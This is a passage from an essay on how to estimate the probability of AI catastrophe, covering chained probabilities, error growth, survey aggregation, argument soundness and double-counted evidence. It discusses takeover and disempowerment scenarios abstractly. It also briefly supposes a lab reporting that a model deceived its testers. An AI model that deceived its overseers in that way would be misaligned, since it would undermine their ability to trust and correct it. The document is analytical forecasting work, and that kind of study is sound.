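Failing to update can cause a large error even when every step looks reasonable on its own. Suppose an argument for AI catastrophe has six steps, all of which depend on how hard it is to control advanced AI. Each step has an 80% chance of happening if control is hard and a 20% chance if it is easy. You think the two cases are equally likely, so you give each step, considered alone, a probability of 50%.

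Multiplying those six figures gives 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. But if control is hard, the probability that all six steps happen is 0.8⁶, or 26.2%, and if control is easy, it is 0.2⁶, or 0.006%. The average of the two is 13.1%, more than eight times the 1.6% figure.

The chain rule gives the same answer if you update at each step. The first step is four times as likely when control is hard as when it is easy, so once it happens, the probability that control is hard rises to 80%. The second step then has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%, not 50%. The table continues the calculation.

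| Step | Chance that control is hard, given the earlier steps | Chance of this step, given the earlier steps | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 80% | 68% | 34% |
| 3 | 94% | 76% | 26% |
| 4 | 98.5% | 79.1% | 21% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 79.8% | 16% |
| 6 | 99.9% | 79.9% | 13% |

After three steps you are almost sure which world you are in, and each later step reduces the remaining probability by only about a fifth. So a long chain isn't necessarily weak. For example, rain on a whole street requires rain on every house, but once it has rained on the first ninety-nine, the chance of rain on the hundredth is well above 50%.

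The same correction applies to safeguards. If any one of six safeguards would save humanity, and each has a 50% chance of failing, a shared weakness raises the chance that they all fail from 1.6% to 13%. Bentham's Bulldog's estimate of 2.6% may be too low for this reason. He gave advanced alignment methods the same 70% chance of working as ordinary training, although they matter only if ordinary training has failed. That failure would be evidence that alignment is hard, so the advanced methods should get a lower chance unless they work in a very different way. Cutting their 70% to 50% would raise his estimate to 4.3%.

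A shared unknown has the opposite effect when any one of several routes could lead to the outcome. If six routes each have a 50% chance of leading to catastrophe, treating them as independent gives a risk of 98.4%. In the example above, where all are 80% likely or all are 20% likely, the risk is 86.9%, because the routes tend to fail together. Earlier steps can also make later ones less likely. For example, a trillion dollars of damage by AI systems might frighten governments into acting, so properly conditioning on that damage could lower the estimated probability of disempowerment.

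### Ten factors and a forecast of 0.4%

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) uses a much longer chain than Silver's. Ari Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI with a strong record in forecasting competitions. They entered the paper in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, whose judges put the chance of such AI by 2043 at between 10% and 45%. "Transformative" AGI here means AI that people can quickly and cheaply train to do nearly all valuable work at about human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders set the limit at $25 an hour and required that the systems already be in use on a large scale. They estimated ten factors, each on the assumption that the earlier ones hold, and then repeated the exercise for 2100.

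| Factor | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 85% |
| A way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% | Not applicable |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% | 75% |
| Cheap, capable robots | 60% | 90% |
| Huge growth in chip and power production | 46% | 99% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 90% |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% | 95% |
| No derailment by war | 70% | 90% |
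| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 95% |
| No derailment by a severe depression | 95% | 98% |
| Product | 0.4% | 41% |

The lowest figure, 16%, combines a guess about software with a forecast about hardware. They estimate that the human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, and think it 80% likely that AGI will need between a ten-thousandth of that and ten thousand times as much. They also estimate that hardware in 2023 was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than the brain, and expect that efficiency to improve by at most about a hundredfold within fifteen years.

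The paper discusses Silver's mistake and whether its own framework is "a trick". Its two authors say they chose general steps that leave room for many kinds of AI, and that they updated the probabilities of later steps on the assumption that earlier ones had succeeded. Their figure for chip and power production, for example, is much higher than it would be without that assumption. They also think progress towards AGI would make war and regulation more likely, so conditioning on that progress lowers their estimates of the chance of avoiding either. They offer the 41% for 2100 as evidence that the method can produce a high number.

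The result for 2100 shows that multiplying ten factors doesn't have to give a tiny product. But it doesn't show that the figures for 2043 are right, or that they account well enough for shared causes. The biggest shared cause is how much early AI speeds up research and manufacturing. A large speed-up would make all five technical factors more likely together. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect only gradual gains, because steam engines, electricity and computer chips all helped to improve their own production without causing explosive growth.

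Readers who disagree can apply the paper's suggestion for closely linked factors, which is to keep the least likely one and set the others to 100%. This leaves 16% for the five technical factors, and the other five multiply to 38%, so the total is 6%. That is fifteen times the published number but still below the judges' range. Even with this extreme assumption about shared causes, the result supports "unlikely by 2043" but not "less than 1%".

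Five of the factors require that something not derail progress, so they stay open until 2043 or until transformative AGI arrives. The technical factors are easier to update, and the first three are the ones to watch. Someone who thinks that progress since 2023 has settled the first two, algorithms and learning, should raise the forecast from 0.4% to 1.7%. If running costs also fell far enough, the forecast would rise to 10.4%, reaching the bottom of the judges' range.

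Allyn-Feuer and Sanders conclude with "a fair degree of certainty" that existential risk from AI will not become pressing within twenty years, but their calculation covers only cheap and widespread AI. Early on, they describe a superintelligence that destroys humanity in a single strike with engineered viruses or tiny robots, and they note that neither cost nor large-scale use would matter to such an attack. They then set that possibility aside to concentrate on AI that does ordinary work in bulk. Their calculation therefore can't support their conclusion about an expensive system that needs to succeed only once.

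### What experiments on judgement predict

Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people judge combined and divided claims, with mixed results. Some of the findings support Pinker. In the best-known experiment on the conjunction fallacy, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda as bright, outspoken and concerned with social justice, then asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Most people chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

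Tversky and Kahneman found the same error among professional forecasters. One group judged the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in the following year. Another judged the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two superpowers would then break off relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, even though its event was narrower, because the invasion made the break easier to imagine. By the same reasoning, a detailed story of an AI takeover will seem too likely to someone who judges it as a whole. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps counteracts this, since the product can't exceed the probability of any one step.

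Support theory, which Tversky developed with Derek Koehler, makes a different prediction. It holds that people judge descriptions of events, and that a description seems more probable when it spells out what it includes. When people separately estimate the probabilities of death from heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, their estimates tend to add up to more than the probability others give for "natural causes". A list of ways AI could destroy humanity should therefore raise estimates of the risk, and a list of ways humanity could survive should lower them.

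In an appendix, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list twenty futures without transformative AGI and two with it, and suggest that 2 in 22, or 9%, could serve as a neutral starting point. They then concede that someone who listed twenty futures with it and two without could argue just as well for 91%.

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested whether people notice what a list leaves out. They used a diagram called a fault tree to divide the possible causes of a car not starting into branches, such as a flat battery or a faulty fuel system, with a last branch for "all other problems". Participants estimated what share of failures belonged to each branch. Some saw a tree with several important branches removed, and they treated the shortened list as nearly complete. Their share for "all other problems" should have been higher by as much as the missing branches had accounted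 for, but it rose by far less.

For an AI argument, the direction of that error depends on what the argument leaves out. Someone who reads six steps to catastrophe may forget other routes to it and put the risk too low. Harms, for example, found that Bentham's Bulldog's stages omit misuse and gradual loss of control. A reader of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* may forget safeguards that the book doesn't discuss and put the risk too high. The table summarizes these effects.

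| What people judge | Main source of error | Likely effect on the estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| One detailed story of catastrophe | Conjunction fallacy | Too high |
| A chain of steps to catastrophe | Too little updating; middling probabilities; missing routes | Too low |
| A chain of things that must go right for survival | Too little updating; middling probabilities | Too high |
| A long list of routes to catastrophe | Unpacking | Too high |
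| A long list of ways to survive | Unpacking | Too low |

Participants in these studies answered short questions. Their mistakes suggest which way a careful writer may err, but not how much to correct the estimate of someone who has spent months on an argument.

Yudkowsky's objection also applies to arguments for doom that say survival requires many separate successes. Suppose the true probability of survival is 90%, and a pessimist divides survival into 24 things that must all go right. A reader who gives each one 95%, which sounds generous, gets a 29% chance of survival (0.95²⁴). To get 90%, she would have to give each one about 99.6%, and few people feel comfortable giving probabilities that high.

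### The case for splitting anyway

Carlsmith anticipated much of this criticism. He warns that readers may fail to update on earlier premises when estimating later ones, and that adding premises may lower the final probability. But he argues that an undivided claim can hide its assumptions, that a bias in one method doesn't make another method better, and that some outcomes do require many things to happen.

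He is right that skipping the calculation doesn't remove the assumptions. Someone who simply states a 40% risk of AI takeover is still assuming that people will build powerful systems, fail to control them and be unable to recover. Writing these claims down lets a critic question each one. Neither Yudkowsky's complaint nor Pinker's shows which of the claims is false.

In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman defends splitting an argument into steps, drawing on his own estimate for cryonics, which means freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them later. Yudkowsky had called that estimate "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". Kaufman replies that he conditioned every step on the earlier ones and saw only one serious route to revival. He adds that he wanted cryonics to work and had chosen the probability at which he would sign up before he calculated the estimate. But he concedes that it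 is hard to adjust later probabilities properly after imagining that several surprising steps have succeeded. An early version of his estimate also had so many categories for "other" problems that they alone implied a 75% chance of failure.

Kaufman also points to businesses that estimate how many people will complete each step on the way to a purchase, which he says works much better than guessing the final rate directly. But a shop can count how many visitors fill a basket and how many of those then pay, while no such counts exist for civilisations with a misaligned superintelligence. The businesses' success therefore shows that the arithmetic works with measured rates, but is little evidence that it works with guesses. A forecaster who joined the online discussion of Carlsmith's draft gave a closer comparison. He said that good geopolitical forecasters often divide a question into steps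 because people tend to overestimate the chance that a tense situation will lead to war. The longest chain he remembered using had four steps.

Yudkowsky uses the history of nuclear fission to argue that a low probability can sound cautious without being justified. The physicist Enrico Fermi thought there was a "remote possibility", which he put at 10%, that splitting uranium would release neutrons and so make a chain reaction possible. Leo Szilard and Isidor Rabi thought it more likely, and a chain reaction did turn out to be possible. Yudkowsky argues that Fermi had no physical reason for such a low figure, because existing knowledge suggested chain reactions by default and only some unknown fact could have ruled them out. He adds that people often drive a probability down by listing everything that must happen while leaving out the alternatives.

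The comparison is a good reason not to assume that 10% is a modest estimate. But 10% events should happen one time in ten, so a single success doesn't prove that Fermi was wrong. Yudkowsky also doesn't show that Fermi reached his number by multiplying steps. And fission had a developed physical theory behind it, whereas the claim that AI will overpower humanity rests much more on argument. Similarly, another participant in the discussion of Carlsmith's draft wrote that most events as specific as an AI takeover never happen, so if the only evidence for one is an argument, people must ask how likely that argument is to be right.

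### Testing a chain for distortion

An author can check each step after the first by writing down its probability on its own and its probability assuming the earlier steps have happened. If the two are equal, the author should be able to explain why the earlier steps carry no information about this one. In the six-step example, this check would change the second step's probability from 50% to 68%.

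To test whether the number of steps affects the total, researchers could ask one group to estimate a two-step version of an argument, another a six-step version and a third a twelve-step version. If the totals fall steadily as the number of steps rises, the splitting is probably affecting them. It also helps to compare the product of a person's step estimates with their direct estimate of the conclusion. A gap like the one between Kokotajlo's 44% and 65% may come from routes to the conclusion that the premises leave out or from inconsistent judgement, and only further questions can show which.

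Someone should also estimate the probability of avoiding catastrophe, using a separate account of how humanity stays safe. If one version gives a 5% chance of catastrophe and the other a 70% chance of avoiding it, the missing 25 percentage points measure the effect of the wording. Carlsmith wrote positive versions of his argument too, but he replaced each probability with its complement (65% became 35%, for example), so the two versions were bound to agree. Different people would have to estimate the two versions without seeing each other's answers.

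Finally, the author should list other routes to the same outcome and give a figure for routes that nobody has named. Carlsmith told a critic that scenarios outside his premises probably made up no more than about half of the risk. At that limit, his 5% would become 10%, a larger increase than the one or two percentage points he suggested in the report. But *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy*, a forum post, shows how long lists of routes can inflate the estimate. If ten independent routes each have a true probability of 1%, the chance that at least one leads to catastrophe is 9.6%. An author who finds 1% too extreme and gives each route 5% will report 40%.

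## How does error grow along a chain?

Each probability in a chain may be too high or too low, and multiplying the probabilities also multiplies their errors. A subjective probability has no measured frequency to check it against, so "error" here means the gap between the number someone gives and the number they would give after weighing all the available evidence well. These errors may build up or cancel in the product, depending mainly on whether the estimates are all too high or all too low, or a mix of both.

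### Six errors of a factor of two

Suppose the right probability for a step is p and someone states p × e. If e is 2, the stated figure is twice what it should be, and if e is ½, it is half. In a six-step chain the errors combine into a total error E:

E = e₁ × e₂ × e₃ × e₄ × e₅ × e₆

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log E = log e₁ + log e₂ + log e₃ + log e₄ + log e₅ + log e₆

If the errors are independent, and as likely to be too high as too low, the typical total error on a log scale grows with the square root of the number of steps. Six steps that are each off by a factor of two are then typically off by a factor of 2^√6 in total, or about 5.5. If all six are off in the same direction, the errors don't cancel, and the total is a factor of 2⁶, or 64.

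If a coin toss decided the error at each of the six steps, heads could make the estimate double the correct value and tails could make it half. The product would be exactly right 31% of the time, when there are three heads and three tails. It would be off by a factor of 4 in 47% of cases, by 16 in 19% and by 64 in 3%. The 5.5 is an average of these errors (their root mean square on a logarithmic scale).

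| Steps | Error in each step | Typical total error if independent | Total error if all lean the same way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 times | 2.0 times | 3.4 times |
| 3 | 2 times | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| 6 | 1.5 times | 2.7 times | 11 times |
| 6 | 2 times | 5.5 times | 64 times |
| 10 | 1.5 times | 3.6 times | 58 times |
| 10 | 2 times | 9.0 times | 1,024 times |

One person's errors are unlikely to be independent. Someone who underrates future AI capabilities will probably set the probabilities for timelines, damage and disempowerment too low. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, six estimates that are each typically off by a factor of two give a product that is typically off by a factor of about 24.

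Disagreements between people show the same pattern. Kokotajlo gave all six of Carlsmith's premises higher probabilities than Carlsmith did. None was more than 2.4 times Carlsmith's, but their product was about 8.5 times as high. If differences of the same sizes had each been equally likely to be upward or downward, the two products would typically have differed by a factor of about three.

Splitting a claim into steps therefore doesn't always improve accuracy. Suppose someone's direct guess is typically off by a factor of two, but if they split the claim into two steps, their estimate for each step is typically off by a factor of 1.5. If the errors are independent, the product is typically off by a factor of about 1.8, which is slightly better than the direct guess. If both errors are in the same direction, the product is typically off by a factor of 2.25, which is worse.

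### The ceiling at 100%

The calculation above assumes that any probability can double, but a 65% step can rise by a factor of only 1.54 before it reaches 100%. Carlsmith's six figures multiply to 5.1%, so the product can rise by a factor of at most 19.5, which would require every premise to be certain. Doubling each figure, with a cap at 100%, gives 64%, about 12 times his total. Halving each figure gives 0.08%, which is lower than his total by a factor of 64. Large errors can therefore lower a product by a larger factor than they can raise it.

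Working with odds avoids the problem, because doubling the odds of a claim never raises its probability to 100%. The odds are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 80% corresponds to odds of 4 to 1. Doubling those odds gives 8 to 1, or 89%. If Carlsmith doubled the odds on every premise, his overall probability would rise to about 18%, and if he halved them, it would fall to 0.9%.

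Errors behave differently in a chain that ends near certainty, where one badly misjudged step matters more than slight overconfidence at every step. For example, a 95% chance of doom could come from six steps at 99.1% each. The 0.9% doubts are so small that they roughly add up instead of multiplying, so doubling all of them lowers the total only to 90%. Lowering just one step to 70% reduces the total to 67%.

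### Five thousand mixed forecasts

Varying the steps one at a time doesn't show how their uncertainties combine. Alex Bates, a health economist, tried to show this by simulation in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay he posted online in 2022 under the name Froolow. He wrote it for a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that put the chance of catastrophe at 15% if people invent AGI and said an estimate as low as 3% would change its plans substantially.

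He surveyed 42 people from online communities that discuss AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. His questions resembled Carlsmith's premises, but they took the invention of AGI for granted and set no deadline. The average answers were:

- 97.2% that people have strong incentives to build and use AGI;
- 72.8% that aligned systems are at first much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive;
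- 62.5% that nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task;
- 85.1% that it meets situations that give it the power to do great damage;
- 57.0% that it goes on to disempower nearly all of humanity permanently;
- 87.2% that this is an existential catastrophe.

These multiply to 18.7%. The third item restricts the total to AI that nobody meant to cause harm, so it leaves out deliberate misuse.

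Bates then borrowed a method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why people see no signs of alien civilisations. A computer picked one respondent's answer to the first question at random, another's to the second, and so on, then multiplied the six answers together. It did this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, while about one in 20 was 50% or higher. His headline figure, 1.6%, is the geometric mean of the odds, found by multiplying the odds from all 5,000 results, taking the 5,000th root, and converting the answer back into a probability.

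Many of the results are low partly because no answer can exceed 100%. Four answers of 60% multiply to 13%. A fifth answer of 10% lowers the total to 1.3%, and a sixth can't raise it, even at 100%. When Bates varied each of Carlsmith's own figures by no more than 1%, the results stayed close to Carlsmith's total, so the skew comes from large disagreements between respondents.

A few extreme answers had a lot of influence. When Bates dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, the geometric mean rose to about 7%. He had also changed answers of 0% to 1%, because a single answer with odds of zero would have made the geometric mean zero. This sensitivity to one person's answer makes the geometric mean an awkward headline figure.

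### Which average?

Suppose two kinds of world are equally likely, one where the risk of catastrophe is 0.1% and one where it is 20%. The arithmetic mean of the two risks is 10.05%. Their geometric mean, √(0.001 × 0.2), is 1.4%, and the geometric mean of the odds is 1.6%.

Critics of the essay argue that a person in this position must give the arithmetic mean. Out of 2,000 such worlds, 1,000 of each kind, we should expect one catastrophe among the safer worlds and 200 among the more dangerous ones. That is 201 in 2,000, or 10.05%. The rule behind this is the law of total probability:

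P(X) = P(world 1) × P(X given world 1) + P(world 2) × P(X given world 2)

The arithmetic mean follows from the axioms of probability, so replacing it with a geometric mean is inconsistent. A bookmaker who used the geometric mean of 1.4% would charge $1.40 for a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens, and would lose more than $8 per ticket on average.

Bates's own results imply an overall probability above 1.6%. If there is a 5% chance of being in a world with a risk of at least 50%, those worlds alone contribute at least 2.5% (0.05 × 0.5) to it. The arithmetic mean of all 5,000 results was about 9.7%.

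The comparison with alien civilisations fails here because the two cases average different quantities. If a coin toss decided whether the universe held ten billion other civilisations or none, the expected number would be five billion, yet there would be a 50% chance that we were alone. The expected number can therefore be large even when the probability of zero is substantial. In the AI case, the quantity being averaged is the probability of the event, and averaging it over possible worlds gives the answer people want.

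The simulation also mixed answers from different people, which removed any correlation between a respondent's answers. Suppose one person gives all six steps 10% and another gives them all 99%. Multiplying each person's answers gives one in a million and 94%, so someone who thinks the two are equally likely to be right should say 47%. Drawing each answer at random from either person gives an average of only 2.6%, because nearly every chain then contains at least one 10%. Bates acknowledged that his method is "incredibly brittle" when the answers are correlated. After a reader raised the point, he multiplied each respondent's own answers instead, and the arithmetic mean rose to about 17%.

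The table shows how much the result depends on the calculation. All six figures come from the same survey.

| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Direct estimates of the total, geometric mean of odds | 23.2% |
| Average answer to each question, then multiplied | 18.7% |
| Each respondent's own product, arithmetic mean | 17% |
| Mixed answers, arithmetic mean | 9.7% |
| Each respondent's own product, geometric mean of odds | 2.3% |
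| Mixed answers, geometric mean of odds | 1.6% |

Defenders of the geometric mean of odds point out that it is a common way to combine several people's forecasts of one event, and that it has beaten the arithmetic mean in some large comparisons. That would be a reason to use it on the respondents' totals, but the result depends on which totals are used. It gives 2.3% for the products of their answers and 23.2% for the totals they gave when Bates asked them directly. Nothing in the survey shows which is closer to the truth. A funder who wants the respondents' collective opinion would have to choose which totals to use as well as which average.

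### What the skew still shows

Bates cared more about the shape of the distribution than about the 1.6% figure, and part of his argument holds despite the criticism. In the two-world example, someone with an overall probability of 10% should expect to eventually move to either 0.1% or 20% if she gets good evidence. Someone who is sure that the risk is 10% in every possible world has the same overall probability but has nothing more to learn about the risk. The first person should spend money to find out which world she is in, and she may want a different plan for each.

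In the survey, answers to the question about disempowerment best separated low overall risk estimates from high ones. They also differed most between self-described experts and the whole group, averaging 75.9% and 57.0% respectively. Bates concluded that research on whether people could contain a hostile AI would be more informative to a funder than research on any other step. Carlsmith's reviewers also disagreed strongly about this premise, so the advice doesn't depend on the disputed average.

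But the distribution describes how much the respondents disagreed, which may be a poor guide to how uncertain they were. If all 42 had been torn between 1% and 99% on a question and had written 50%, the simulation would have shown no spread for that question. So although half the simulated results are below 3%, this doesn't mean there is a 50% chance that we live in a world where the risk is that low.

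The skew also depends on the form of the argument. If similar respondents had rated six things that must all go right for humanity to survive, mixing their answers would have produced many very low chances of survival. The essay's conclusion would then have been that we probably live in a dangerous world.

### When the argument itself is wrong

Even perfect estimates for every step leave the possibility that the argument is flawed. It may omit an important route, rest on a false theory of how AI training works, or contain a mistake in the arithmetic. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what this does to a risk estimate. They were writing about particle accelerators, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. They point out that a calculation gives the probability of disaster only on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. The overall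 probability is

P(X) = P(X given the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(X given it is not) × P(not sound)

This is the law of total probability again, with "the argument is sound" and "the argument is not sound" as the two worlds.

Suppose a report puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is flawed. If the chance of disaster is one in a thousand when the report is flawed, the overall risk is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

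Ord and colleagues divide an argument's soundness into three parts: an adequate theory, an adequate model built on it, and correct calculations. Lord Kelvin's theory was inadequate when he estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had the right theory but left lithium-7's contribution out of their model, and a bomb they expected to yield 4 to 8 megatons yielded 15. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

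Arguments about AI can fail in the same ways. Bentham's Bulldog uses a model that omits gradual loss of control, and Cappelen and colleagues miscalculate the figure for their hesitant pessimist.

It is hard to say how often such flaws occur. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as papers in top journals. They also cite a sample in which about 11% of the statistical results in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors. In a safety analysis they discuss, about 30 steps of reasoning led to an estimate that one risk from the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American accelerator, was below two in a billion a year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere in the analysis would be about 0.3%, over a million times the risk being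 estimated. AI arguments have fewer steps but aren't based on tested physics, so their chance of failure is probably much higher.

A flaw in a safety argument doesn't mean the danger is real. A particle accelerator had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the Earth's survival so far is weak evidence of safety, since nobody would be here to observe its destruction. After correcting for this, they put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion a year. A legal study, *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), concludes that the upper limit on the risk from CERN's Large Hadron Collider depends mostly on the chance that the safety assessment is flawed. The actual risk may be far lower, depending on how likely disaster would be if the assessment were wrong.

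### The fallback needs its own argument

Apply the formula to a pessimistic argument about AI. It gives a 90% chance of catastrophe and is 70% likely to be sound, and if it isn't sound, the chance of catastrophe is 5%. The overall probability is

0.90 × 0.70 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.63 + 0.015 = 64.5%

The 5% fallback matters as much as any step in the argument. Raising it to 50% would make the result 78%. The table keeps the chance of soundness at 70% and varies the other two numbers.

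| Probability if the argument is sound | Fallback 1% | Fallback 5% | Fallback 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69.6% | 70.8% | 84.3% |
| 90% | 63.3% | 64.5% | 78.0% |
| 10% | 7.3% | 8.5% | 22.0% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 2.2% | 15.7% |
| One in a million | 0.3% | 1.5% | 15.0% |

Someone who rejects the pessimistic argument can't just assign catastrophe a probability of zero. The conclusion of a bad argument may still be true for other reasons, and the right fallback probability depends on how the argument fails. The fallback should be low if the argument fails because ordinary training turns out to make AI systems reliably safe, but higher if it fails because it describes the wrong route to catastrophe, since other routes remain. Averaging over these cases requires further judgements, which may also be wrong. Ord and colleagues accept that no argument can fully allow for its own failure. For the Large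 Hadron Collider, they thought that people had very little idea what fallback to use, and that anyone proposing a very low one owed a substantive argument for it.

The formula limits confidence in both catastrophe and safety. If an argument that catastrophe is certain has a 30% chance of being unsound, it can support an overall probability of 95% only with a fallback above 83%. An argument that catastrophe is impossible, with the same chance of being unsound, can support a risk below 1% only with a fallback below about 3%. With a 5% fallback, a 95% probability of catastrophe requires an argument for catastrophe that is about 95% likely to be sound, and a 0.1% probability requires an argument for safety that is at least 98% likely to be sound.

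Thorstad's total for Carlsmith's premises, 0.00002%, holds only if the reasoning behind it is almost certainly sound. Suppose the risk is 5% if that reasoning is flawed. The chance of a flaw would then have to be below four in a million to add less risk than the estimate itself. A 1% chance of a flaw would raise the total to 0.05%, about 2,500 times his figure. That is still a low risk, so the correction undermines the precision of his estimate more than his optimism.

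Middling estimates change less. If an argument gives 5% and the fallback is also 5%, the combined estimate is 5% however likely the argument is to be unsound. If the fallback is 20% and the argument has a 70% chance of being sound, the combined estimate is 9.5%. This stability can mislead, since an estimate may stay at 5% only because its author chose a fallback close to it.

Using the formula can also mean counting the same doubt twice. Some people give a step 60% instead of 90% because they distrust the reasoning behind it. If they then discount the whole argument because it may be unsound, they apply part of that discount twice. They can avoid this by either estimating the steps as if the reasoning were right and then applying the formula, or including every doubt in the steps and not using the formula.

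A separate argument for the same conclusion can reduce the chance that all the arguments fail. Ord and colleagues praise a safety study of the Large Hadron Collider for adding arguments in this way. The study argued that any black holes would evaporate, that stable ones would probably keep an electric charge, and that if both claims were wrong, the long lives of dense stars showed that the holes would grow too slowly to matter. Two arguments that each have a 30% chance of failing will both fail only 9% of the time if their failures are independent. If they share the assumption most likely to be false, the chance that both fail stays close to 30%.

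## When do estimates that agree add no new evidence?

When people reach the same estimate, their agreement adds support only if they relied at least partly on different evidence. One person can also make a chain of estimates look better supported than it is, by using a single observation to raise the probabilities of several steps or by letting belief in the conclusion raise the probabilities of the premises.

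### One observation, several steps

Suppose an argument for catastrophe has six steps, each with a probability of 50% given the earlier ones, so their product is 1.6%. A laboratory then reports that a model deceived its testers. You thought such a report had a 60% chance if the first step is true (advanced AI is hard to align) and a 30% chance if it is false, so the report should raise the probability of the first step from 50% to 67%. If the later steps make no further difference to whether such a report appears, their probabilities should stay at 50%, and the product rises to 2.1%. Someone who raises all six probabilities to 67%, because deception seems relevant to each step, gets 8.8%.

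The mistake is easy to make, since deception does bear on whether AI systems will cause damage or take power. But it does so mainly by showing that alignment is hard, which the later steps already assume. For an observation E and two steps, A and B, the correct change is

P(A and B given E) / P(A and B) = [P(E given A) / P(E)] × [P(E given A and B) / P(E given A)]

The first bracket is the change in step A and the second is the change in step B. P(E given A) cancels, which leaves P(E given A and B) / P(E). No probability exceeds 1, so an observation can multiply the probability of a whole chain by at most 1/P(E). The report of deception had an overall probability of 45%, so it could multiply the chain's probability by at most 2.2. The person who raised all six steps went from 1.6% to 8.8%, a factor of 5.6, so they must have counted the report more than once.

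To test a chain for this error, its author can list the main observations behind it, mark each step whose probability a given observation E raised, and check that those increases multiply to no more than 1/P(E). A similar limit applies to reassuring observations. If friendly behaviour from today's models would be 80% likely even if the whole chain came true, seeing it can lower the product by at most a fifth. A sceptic who uses that behaviour to halve three separate steps exceeds this limit, because the product falls by seven-eighths.

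Courts can make the same mistake. *Biased and Biasing* (Dror, 2025) gives the example of a DNA examiner who knows that an eyewitness has identified the suspect, which influences how the examiner interprets a mixed sample. The court then hears from both the eyewitness and the examiner, and counts the eyewitness's identification twice.

### Reasoning back from the conclusion

Someone who already expects AI to destroy humanity may find each premise more convincing because of that expectation, then cite the premises to support it. Someone who finds the idea absurd may do the reverse. *Justice at Risk* describes experiments in which students and police officers who initially believed a suspect was guilty let that belief affect how they judged an alibi or other evidence. That judgement then affected how they judged the next piece of evidence. *Diverging Decisions* describes experiments in which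 mock jurors distorted new evidence to fit the verdict they already favoured, even after a warning. Confident jurors were more likely to do so.

Reasoning from a conclusion to a premise is sometimes correct. A doctor who confirms measles with a blood test can become more confident that the patient met an infected person, because the test is separate evidence of measles. But nobody has observed an AI catastrophe. The belief that one will happen comes from the premises themselves, from other arguments or from other people's opinions, and anyone who uses that belief to raise the probabilities of the premises must be able to say which. If it came from the premises, it adds no new evidence for them.

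Researchers could test whether an argument's conclusion affects estimates of its premises by hiding the conclusion from some forecasters. Dror recommends that fingerprint examiners document the print from the crime scene before they see the suspect's. Similarly, two groups could estimate the chance that AI systems will carry out long-term plans by 2040, one as part of an argument about curing diseases and the other as part of an argument about takeover. If the groups' estimates differ, the conclusion is probably affecting them.

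### Borrowed numbers

Few people have time to study AI risk in depth, so many rely on someone else's estimate. This is often sensible for each person. But if a forecaster publishes a figure of 10% and ninety readers adopt it, a survey of all ninety-one will show strong agreement based on only one person's judgement.

The forum post *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* recommends that people say whose views they rely on, and suggests that this would also help discussions of p(doom). A contributor to the forum page *broad timelines* usually states numbers close to their own view to avoid "deference cascades", but admits that they formed this view by talking to many people. A survey can check how much people rely on others by asking each person for two estimates, one that ignores other people's opinions and one that takes them into account. It can also ask whose change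 of mind would lead them to change their own.

It helps to collect the first estimates before any discussion. People who learn what others think tend to move towards the more common values, and *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* notes that the group can then seem to agree on a number far from the truth. But discussion can also improve estimates. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments in which 2,885 people estimated quantities and could revise their answers, in most groups after learning what others thought. Groups were more likely to improve when their first estimates included a long tail of very high values, which would otherwise have dominated the average. So discussion may improve the average while making the agreement less informative.

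### How many opinions is a crowd worth?

Even people who never copy each other may share teachers, books and assumptions, and so make similar errors. Suppose n people estimate the same quantity. Their errors average zero, each has variance σ², and each pair has correlation r. The variance of their average combines n variances and n(n − 1) covariances of rσ² each, divided by n²:

Variance of the average = (σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)r]

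The average of m independent people would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent opinions:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

As n grows, m approaches 1/r and never passes it.

| Correlation of errors | 2 people | 10 people | 100 people | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
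| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

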